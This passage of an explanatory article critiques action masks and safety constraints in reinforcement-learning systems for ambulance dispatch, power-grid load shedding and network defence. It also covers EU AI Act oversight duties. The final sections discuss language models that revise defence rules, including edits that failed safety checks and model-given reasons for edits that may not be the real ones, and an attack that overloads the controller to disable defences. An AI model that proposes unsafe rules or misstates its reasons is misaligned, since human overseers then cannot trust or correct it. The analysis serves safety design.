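The perfect score is less impressive than it looks, because the agent's input practically contains the answer. Suppose three hospitals are 12, 15 and 31 minutes away. For each one, the input gives the travel time, whether a vehicle can get there, and how many minutes slower it is than the fastest option (0, 3 and 19). The software must already have found the fastest hospital to calculate these differences. The agent only has to pick the permitted hospital with a difference of 0, which one line of ordinary code could do without any training.

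Tonwe deliberately included this item to turn a hard search into a simpler task of recognising a pattern. The results show that one kind of network learned to find the zero and another didn't, but not that learning improves dispatch. Tonwe did not test the same agent without the mask, so the results also don't show how much the mask contributed.

Tonwe also claims a reduction in response times of over 35%, which fits the figures for the 197 incidents. The fastest facility took 31.17 minutes on average, so the nearest one took 48.54, and the difference is 36% of the longer time. But the whole saving comes from using road travel times instead of distance, and a program that only read the table would achieve it too.

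The reward is meant to be fair to remote areas, because a minute's delay in a village lowers the reward as much as a minute's delay in the city. In this simulation, however, rewarding the shortest average response time would lead to the same choices. Facilities never run out of vehicles, so sending the fastest responder to one incident doesn't delay the response to another.

The 303 unsolved incidents matter more for the design of a screen. An incident presumably counts as unsolvable when no facility of the right type is reachable, so the mask left the agent with no permitted action in 61% of test incidents. In the training set, this happened in only 2 of 2,000 incidents. Tonwe says the test set includes more remote places. Tonwe also found errors in OpenStreetMap that disconnect parts of the road network, so in some of these incidents the mask may have blocked reachable facilities because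 the map was missing a stretch of road.

The caller needs a responder in either case, so a dispatch system needs a fallback action for these calls, such as passing them to a human dispatcher who may know the road. Tonwe instead uses the gaps for planning. It maps the areas with poor service and suggests sites for new facilities. In the district of Khana, for example, it estimates that one new health facility would cut the average response time from 18.96 to 5.25 minutes.

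The map can also cause the opposite error. If a bridge collapses, the table still lists the route over it, and the mask permits a facility that no vehicle can reach. Tonwe identifies this as a likely failure and suggests adding live traffic data, then running the agent alongside human dispatchers without giving it control. That trial would also show how often the mask blocks a facility that an experienced dispatcher would have used.

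### When sending one ambulance leaves a gap

In real dispatch, the ambulance that can arrive first is not always the best one to send. Suppose ambulance A is four minutes from a patient and is the only one in the west of a city, while ambulance B is five minutes away and has three others nearby. Sending A saves a minute now, but the next patient in the west may have to wait ten minutes longer.

Rautenstrauß and Schiffer (2025), in *Optimization-Augmented Machine Learning for Vehicle Operations in Emergency Medical Services*, trained software to make this trade-off. It decides which ambulance to send as soon as a call arrives, and where the crew should wait after finishing with a patient. Each decision has two stages:

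1. A statistical model gives every possible assignment a score, using facts such as the distance, the number of idle ambulances nearby and the number of recent calls in the area.
2. An optimisation program picks the feasible combination of assignments with the highest total score.

In symbols, the second stage is

$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_{y \in \mathcal{Y}(x)} \theta^{\top} y,$$

where $\theta$ contains the scores, $y$ marks the chosen assignments with ones, and $\mathcal{Y}(x)$ is the set of feasible choices in situation $x$. This set does the work of a permitted set. When there is one call and several free ambulances, the program simply takes the highest-scoring ambulance that the rules permit, as an agent with a mask would.

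The rules come from Rautenstrauß and Schiffer's description of the problem and concern operations more than safety. For example, a crew may drive straight from one emergency to another only if the second call is already waiting. Otherwise it must go to a designated waiting place. No rule stops the software from leaving a district without an ambulance, though the scores may discourage it. A city could add a rule that removes any assignment that would leave a district without cover. On a busy night this might block every ambulance, so the city would have to decide when to lift the rule.

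Instead of using reinforcement learning, Rautenstrauß and Schiffer computed the best possible decisions for past days, with all the calls known, and trained the model to imitate them from the information available at the time. They tested it on two weeks of emergency calls from San Francisco in October 2023 and compared it with two common practices, both of which send the closest idle ambulance. In one, the ambulance then returns to a fixed base, and in the other it goes to the closest station.

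With 25 ambulances, the best model cut the average response time at night by 13% compared with fixed bases and 8% compared with the closest station. In the busier afternoon period, the reductions were 7% and 2%. With 50 ambulances they reached 19% and 28%, but one simple model did worse than both practices. These differences could matter to patients, as Rautenstrauß and Schiffer cite a Canadian study of cardiac arrest in which each extra minute before defibrillation lowered the chance of survival by 23%.

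This is better evidence for learning than the OPTIC-ER result, because the model's input doesn't contain the right answer and the number of ambulances is limited. But the simulation is simpler in that ambulances travel in a straight line at 30 km/h and leave the moment they receive a call, whereas OPTIC-ER uses real roads. Rautenstrauß and Schiffer also report cutting the time needed to prepare and train the model by up to 87.9%, from 171 hours to 21, but this doesn't make decisions any faster.

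### The legal duties for dispatch software in Europe

The EU AI Act classes AI systems as high-risk if they evaluate emergency calls, dispatch police, firefighters or medical aid, or decide which calls take priority. Their developers must manage risks throughout the system's life, use suitable data, document the design, build in automatic event logging and achieve an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness.

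Article 14 of the Act also requires human oversight. The system's design must allow the people overseeing it to understand what it can and can't do, recognise when they are trusting it too much, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. The organisation using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Oversight is unlikely to count as effective if the dispatcher can't intervene in time, though the Act doesn't require live approval of every dispatch.

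If OPTIC-ER's mask hid a fire station because of a map error, a dispatcher who saw only the permitted facilities might never think of it. Because dispatchers have the right to disregard the output, the display should still list the blocked station with the reason, such as "no road connection on the map", and let them choose it.

These duties were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) reports an amendment that delays the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for the uses on the Act's list, including emergency dispatch, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws.

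### Cutting power demand in under two seconds

After a short circuit on a power grid, the voltage may stay too low even once the fault has gone. Disconnecting some customers (*load shedding*) can let it recover, but a person has no time to approve this. At present, automatic relays usually do it. Each relay disconnects customers in steps when the local voltage falls below a threshold that engineers have set. The relays are fast but don't coordinate across substations, so together they may disconnect more customers than necessary.

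Vu, Mukherjee and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Load Shedding of Power Systems*, trained an agent to decide how much load to shed at three points on a simulated grid. At each step it could shed between 0 and 20% of the original load at each point. The safety limits come from a standard for transmission grids and become stricter with time:

| Time since the fault ended | Lowest safe voltage, as a share of normal |
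|---|---|
| Up to 0.33 seconds | 70% |
| 0.33 to 0.5 seconds | 80% |
| 0.5 to 1.5 seconds | 90% |
| After 1.5 seconds | 95% |

Vu and colleagues turn each limit into a safety function that is positive when the voltages are acceptable and negative when they are not. Between 0.5 and 1.5 seconds, it is

$$f = 0.3^2 - \max_i\,(V_i - 1.2)^2,$$

where $V_i$ is the voltage at point $i$ as a fraction of the normal level. This is positive if every voltage lies between 0.9 and 1.5. The agent learns from the ordinary reward plus $\lambda f$. After each round of training, the software doubles the weight $\lambda$ if any limit was broken and halves it if none was.

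Suppose the lowest voltage is 0.85 and all the others are close to 1. Then $f$ is $0.09 - 0.1225 = -0.0325$. With a weight of 1 this hardly matters, but after five rounds with violations the weight is 32 and the agent loses about 1 point. The method adjusts the penalty automatically, so the designer doesn't have to guess its size.

The function is highest when every voltage is 1.2, or 20% above normal, so the agent gets more reward for raising the voltage from 1.0 to 1.2 than for leaving it at the normal level. Since shedding load raises the voltage, this could encourage the agent to disconnect customers unnecessarily. The ordinary reward penalizes shed load, but a high value of $\lambda$ could outweigh that penalty.

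Vu and colleagues trained the agent on nine scenarios, with faults at three places on a standard test grid of 39 connection points and 10 generators. They then compared it with an agent trained without the safety term. After a fault at one of the training locations, the agent without the safety term missed the 90% limit at three of the four monitored points, while the agent with it met all the limits at all four. The agent with the safety term also did better after a fault at a location it had not trained on. But two faults are too few to show how often either agent would fail.

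The following year, Vu, Mukherjee and colleagues (2021), in *Barrier Function-based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Control of Power Systems*, replaced the adjustable weight with a *barrier*, a penalty that grows without limit as a voltage approaches its safety limit $L$:

$$B = \sum_i \frac{1}{(V_i - L)^2}$$

They argue that an agent maximising its reward will avoid an infinite penalty and so will almost surely never cross the limit. This would be true if voltages changed smoothly and the limit stayed fixed, but the limit jumps. Just before half a second has passed, the limit is 0.8, so a voltage of 0.85 is safe by 0.05 and the penalty is $1/0.05^2 = 400$. A moment later the limit is 0.9 and the same voltage is too low by 0.05, but the penalty is still 400. If the voltage then falls to 0.80, the penalty drops to 100, although the situation is worse. The ordinary reward also penalises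 low voltages, so the agent isn't necessarily drawn towards them, but the barrier doesn't guarantee that the voltage will stay above the limit.

Both methods put safety into the reward instead of screening actions, so the trained agent can take any action in its range, however low the voltage. The only hard limit is the cap of 20% per step, which is the same in every state. Even trying to shed load at a point where none is left only brings a penalty, though a mask could easily remove that action.

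To enforce the voltage limits, a screen would have to predict the effect of each action. Suppose the agent proposes to shed 5% of the load, and a model of the grid predicts a voltage of 0.87 at the half-second mark. If each extra percentage point adds 0.01, the software could use projection to raise the amount to 8%, which brings the predicted voltage to 0.90. The model would have to be accurate for a fault nobody has seen before and run within a fraction of a second. Some rules need no prediction, such as a ban on disconnecting a hospital. The existing relays could stay in place as a second layer in case the agent does too little.

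### Masks from a cyber security expert

Attacks on computer networks involve discrete actions rather than continuous quantities, so masks suit them well. Wilson, Holmes and colleagues (2024), in *Applying Action Masking and Curriculum Learning Techniques to Improve Data Efficiency*, trained an agent to defend a simulated ship whose propulsion and cooling systems were under attack. At each step, the agent either waits or chooses a machine on the ship's network and isolates it ("contain"), removes its infection ("eradicate") or returns it to use ("recover"). A simulation step doesn't correspond to a fixed amount of real time.

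The researchers based five masking rules on advice from a cyber security expert:

- Do not contain or eradicate a machine that has no alert.
- Do not contain a machine that is already contained.
- Do not eradicate or recover a machine that is not contained.
- Do not start an action on a machine while another is in progress.
- Do not recover a critical machine that is online.

Most of these rules only prevent pointless or impossible steps. The first presumably exists to stop the agent from isolating healthy machines, but it involves a judgement, because an infected machine may not raise an alert. In the hardest version of the simulation, some alerts arrive late, and even then an infected machine has only a 75% chance of raising one at each step. In the other 25% of cases, the mask wrongly blocks the agent from containing the machine, which gives the attacker more time.

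The table compares agents with and without the mask after 2.5 million training steps. It also includes a non-learning program that follows a fixed list of priorities, which the researchers developed with an expert. A higher reward is better, and an agent that won every time scored 0.977.

| Difficulty | Agent without mask | Agent with mask | Fixed program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.977 | 0.977 | 0.988 |
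| Medium | 0.104 | 0.816 | 0.883 |
| Hard | −2.791 | −0.743 | −1.895 |

The mask helped greatly in the medium and hard versions. In the easy version it did not change the final reward, but the agent reached that reward in fewer than 100,000 steps instead of about a million. Wilson and colleagues trained each agent from four random seeds, so the large gaps are unlikely to be luck.

The fixed program beat both agents in the easy and medium versions, so the learning agent was worth having only when alerts were unreliable. Wilson and colleagues suggest that the program did badly in the hard version because it couldn't tell false alarms from real ones. The best score in the hard version, 0.137, came from combining the mask with *curriculum learning*, in which the agent starts with the easy version and moves on to harder ones. Curriculum learning without a mask scored −0.569, slightly better than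 the mask alone.

These are gains in reward and training speed. Wilson and colleagues leave masks for safety-critical actions to future work. On a ship, such a mask might prevent the agent from isolating the propulsion controls in a narrow channel, even if they are infected. It would therefore need data on the ship's position as well as its network.

### Constraints that language models revise

The expert's rules stay the same throughout the ship simulation. In *Multi-Agent LLM Governance for Safe Two-Timescale Reinforcement Learning in SDN-IoT Defense* (Jamshidi, Shahabi and colleagues, 2026), language models revise the rules while the system runs. The system protects a network of connected devices, such as sensors and household appliances. A central program, the controller, tells the network's switches how to handle traffic.

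Each switch has its own agent, which at every step can allow traffic, raise an alert, copy the traffic for inspection, limit its rate, drop it, or quarantine it. The strongest actions require the controller to install new rules on the switch. If many switches take these actions at once during an attack, requests pile up at the controller and the whole network slows down, so defending against one suspicious device can harm all the others.

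The constraints block the actions that burden the controller when its backlog is too long or a switch's rule table is too full. Jamshidi and colleagues call this action masking, but in the published procedure the agent chooses first and the software then replaces a blocked choice with the closest permitted one:

$$a^{*} = \arg\min_{a \in M} D(a, a_{\text{proposed}})$$

$M$ is the set of permitted actions, and $D$ measures how much two actions differ in practice. For example, limiting the rate of a suspicious device's traffic is closer to quarantining the device than allowing the traffic is, because a rate limit still restrains the device.

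In one example from the system's log, 41 requests were waiting at the controller and new rules were taking an average of 168 milliseconds to come into effect when an agent decided to drop some traffic. The software limited the traffic's rate instead, and the backlog fell to 39. The example shows how the replacement works, but not whether dropping the traffic would have been worse.

The published learning formula uses the action the agent proposed, not the one the software carried out. If the code does the same, the agent may credit the wrong action.

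An attacker could also exploit the constraints by sending enough traffic to lengthen the backlog, which can make the system give up its strongest defences before the real attack starts. Jamshidi and colleagues include attacks that overload the controller, and they assume that attackers can watch how the network responds. A designer should also test this two-step strategy.

The agents act at every step, while the revision of the rules takes place much less often. It works as follows:

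1. Software summarises recent events, including delays, backlogs, missed attacks and false alarms.
2. A language model in the role of critic looks for recurring problems.
3. A second role, the compiler, turns the critic's advice into a precise edit. It may change which actions the rules block, the thresholds at which they do so, the weights in the reward, or limits on how often the agents may act. It may not change the agents' neural networks.
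4. Ordinary code checks that the edit has the right format, stays within set ranges and doesn't conflict with other rules.
5. A third role designs simulated attacks, and the software tests the old and new rules against them.
6. The new rules take effect only if they pass a set of hard safety checks and don't make detection, delays or the controller's load worse by more than a set tolerance. Otherwise the old rules stay.

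In the published procedure, a fourth role, the judge, must also approve the edit. All four roles use GPT-4o-mini with different instructions, so a problem the critic overlooks may also be missing from the simulated attacks.

In the tests, the language models proposed 25 edits and the system accepted 11. Seven of the 14 rejected edits violated a hard safety check, so the models often suggested rules that would have been dangerous to use unchecked. The accepted edits improved detection slightly on average, and the rejected ones made it worse. Jamshidi and colleagues report that this difference is statistically significant, but it arises mainly because the system rejects edits that harm detection.

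The overall benefit for detection is small. The abstract reports a 9.1% improvement over agents without constraints in the *macro-F1* score, which combines missed attacks and false alarms into a number between 0 and 1. But the results section gives scores of 0.785 for the full system and 0.773 for the agents alone, which is an improvement of about 1.6%. The effect on stability seems larger. Accepted edits reduced the controller's load by 27.3%, and the share of test runs with a catastrophic overload fell from 11.6% to 2.3%.

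The defence also affects legitimate users. Jamshidi and colleagues define disruption as the share of legitimate traffic that the defence drops, slows or quarantines, and report an average of 28.9. If this is a percentage, as the definition suggests, the defence interfered with more than a quarter of legitimate traffic. They ran the whole network on a single workstation, so the effects on a real network could be quite different.

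### When a person no longer writes the rule

People still make the most important decisions in this system. They decide which edits the language models may propose, which checks an edit has to pass and how much harm is tolerable. They no longer set individual rules, such as forbidding agents to quarantine a device when the backlog exceeds 40. Their judgement about danger now has to be in the tests, because the system has no protection against anything the tests leave out.

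Suppose the network includes a hospital's infusion pumps. An edit that reduces the controller's load but quarantines the pumps more often could pass every check, because the pumps account for too little traffic to affect the averages much. A nurse or technician writing the rules by hand would probably have thought of the pumps. The designers can prevent such quarantines with a hard rule that no edit may change, such as a ban on quarantining medical devices without a person's consent.

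Small losses can also add up. The system compares each edit with the rules in force just before it, and tolerates a slight decline. If the tolerance were 0.01 in the detection score, 11 accepted edits could lower the score by up to 0.11. Designers should also compare every new version with the original rules.

Keeping the old rules whenever an edit fails is a sensible default, but it assumes the old rules are still safe, which may not be true in a new kind of attack. The system should therefore alert a person after several rejected edits in a row, instead of continuing indefinitely with rules that its own critic has flagged.

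The reason for a rule is also harder to establish once a language model has edited it. The warehouse staff who wrote the sealing rule can explain what they feared. A language model can give a plausible reason for its edit, but that may not be why it made the change. Jamshidi and colleagues log every instruction, response and test result, so an investigator can at least find out when a rule changed and which tests it passed.

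Human approval would be least disruptive during the slow revision, because a proposed rule can usually wait for review while the old one remains in force. An agent facing an attack doesn't have time to consult a supervisor. In these tests, a reviewer would have had to read 25 short edits, or only the 11 that passed, and could have checked which devices each edit affects and whether an attacker could trigger it on purpose.
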